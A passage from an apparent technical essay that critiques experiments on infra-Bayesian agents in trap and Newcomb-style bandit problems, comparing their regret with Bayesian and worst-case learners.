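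When most worlds are safe, the medians exaggerate the disadvantage of caution because they leave out the rare risky world in which the Bayesian loses about 600. With those worlds included, the Bayesian's average regret is roughly 7, compared with nearly 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. If the medians are typical of each kind of world, the infra-Bayesian agent does better overall than the greedy Bayesian with the 1% prior when more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

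### Were the comparison agents fair?

The wrong prior in the trap experiment is extreme. A greedy Bayesian that gives probability r to a risky world values the arm that pays more often at 0.7 − 10r and the other arm at 0.3, so it avoids the first arm whenever r is above 0.04. A Bayesian with no information might reasonably start at 0.5, which would make it as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. Even a prior of 0.1 would be high enough, though the true frequency was 0.99. The experiment shows that a Bayesian can lose a lot when it is wrongly confident that the world is safe, but many inaccurate priors would have done no harm.

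The infra-Bayesian agent also started out knowing how the trap worked and that the world might be risky. Both agents had the true world among their hypotheses, but the badly informed Bayesian gave it too little weight. Aryal and colleagues motivate their work with environments that no hypothesis fully describes, but the trap experiment doesn't include one. If the designer had left the risky world out of the infra-Bayesian agent's set, that agent would have pulled the trap too.

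The experiments also lack a comparison with robust reinforcement learning, an older worst-case approach in which an agent prepares for the least favourable model in a set. Aryal and colleagues discuss this approach but compare their program only with Bayesian agents. An ordinary maximin agent given the intervals of the second experiment would always pull the second arm too. It would probably also avoid the trap, since the risky world is always the worst case. The results therefore support worst-case choice in these problems but don't show any benefit from a-measures or the infra-Bayesian update.

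The trap's payoffs also favour caution, because wrongly trusting the arm loses 24 times as much per pull as wrongly avoiding it. The infra-Bayesian agent would avoid the arm even if the stakes were much lower. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.0005 per pull instead of 0.01, the arm would average 0.2 in risky worlds, only 0.1 less than the other arm. The agent would still give up 0.4 a round in safe worlds to avoid losing 0.1 a round in risky ones.

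### Regret that keeps growing

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are linear, so total regret may keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. In a safe world, for instance, their agent keeps losing 0.4 a round. They add that the usual bounds for classical learners assume the learner can settle on a ratifiable policy, which Bell and colleagues showed is not always possible when rewards depend on the policy. This caveat matters for Newcomb-like problems but not for the trap, where rewards depend only on the arm chosen.

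Runs of 100 rounds are too short to show how much this matters. In a risky world, the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior takes an average of 100 pulls to hit its first catastrophe and then avoids the trap, so its total regret averages about 960 however long the run lasts. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret in a safe world passes 960 after 2,400 rounds and reaches 4,000 after 10,000. In a long enough run, the Bayesian with the wrong prior therefore has the lower worst-case regret. This assumes that the agent can carry on after a catastrophe. If the loss of 1,000 stood for the agent's destruction, the Bayesian could not learn from it, and the case for caution would be stronger.

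Part of the linear growth comes from measuring regret against the best reward available in the true world. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* instead uses Kosoy's measure for imprecise bandits, which compares the agent with V*, the highest value any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis. In the second experiment, V* is 0.4 and the agent always averages at least that much, so it has no regret by this measure.

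With the trap, the agent's regret depends on how the designer groups the hypotheses. If a single hypothesis leaves open whether the world is safe, V* is 0.3 and the cautious agent has almost no regret. If "the world is safe" is a separate hypothesis and is true, V* is 0.7 and the agent's regret is again 0.4 a round. To reduce that regret, it would have to risk pulling the arm.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* also gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret, by this measure, grows roughly as √T. The algorithm applies when arms and outcomes are points in balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. Several small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so they are unlikely to have efficient algorithms.

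A simpler version of the algorithm shows how such a learner differs from Aryal and colleagues' agent. The learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it considers possible for each arm and plays the arm with the best worst case. After playing one arm for a block of rounds, it enlarges the set if the average outcome fell outside it. The set starts small, so the learner is optimistic at first and becomes more pessimistic only as the set grows. Aryal and colleagues' agent instead assumes from the start the worst of the possibilities its designer left open.

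### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to include an infra-Bayesian agent with a false belief about its predictor. The trap experiment could be adapted to do this by replacing the risky world with one that has a perfect predictor and the safe world with one that has no predictor. Suppose the predictor is present 99% of the time, but a Bayesian agent assigns only a 1% probability to its presence. The table shows what several agents would do in a single encounter with the two boxes.

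| Agent | One-boxing rate | Regret if the predictor is present | Regret if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, prior 1% | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Bayesian, prior 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Infra-Bayesian, no weights, box always empty if no predictor | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Infra-Bayesian, no weights, coin flip if no predictor | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If the box is always empty without a predictor, the infra-Bayesian agent does no better than the Bayesian with the badly wrong prior. If a coin decides whether the box is full, the agent avoids only half of that Bayesian's loss. The cautious mistake led to the smaller loss in the trap experiment, but here the cautious mistake is to take both boxes, which loses nine times as much as wrongly taking one. The success of worst-case choice in the trap experiment therefore gives little reason to expect it to succeed with a predictor.

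Repeated encounters might help the Bayesian. Suppose the predictor is present, but the agent thinks that a coin flip probably decides whether the opaque box is filled. It takes both boxes each time and finds the opaque one empty. Four empty boxes in a row raise its probability for the predictor from 1% to about 14%, above the threshold of 10%, and it switches to one-boxing after losing 36 in total. If its alternative hypothesis were instead that the box is always empty, the same observations would not change its probabilities, and a greedy Bayesian would go on taking both boxes.

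This test would require only a modest extension of the program. Its slot-machine model already counts payments, and a model of Newcomb's problem could count correct forecasts similarly. A predictor that copies the agent's last act would be harder to include, because the agent would have to remember that act as a state. Aryal and colleagues say that some work beyond their current program is already under way, and they single out multi-step decisions as a priority. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers an algorithm that computes optimal policies for such problems when the number of steps is finite, along with known regret bounds.
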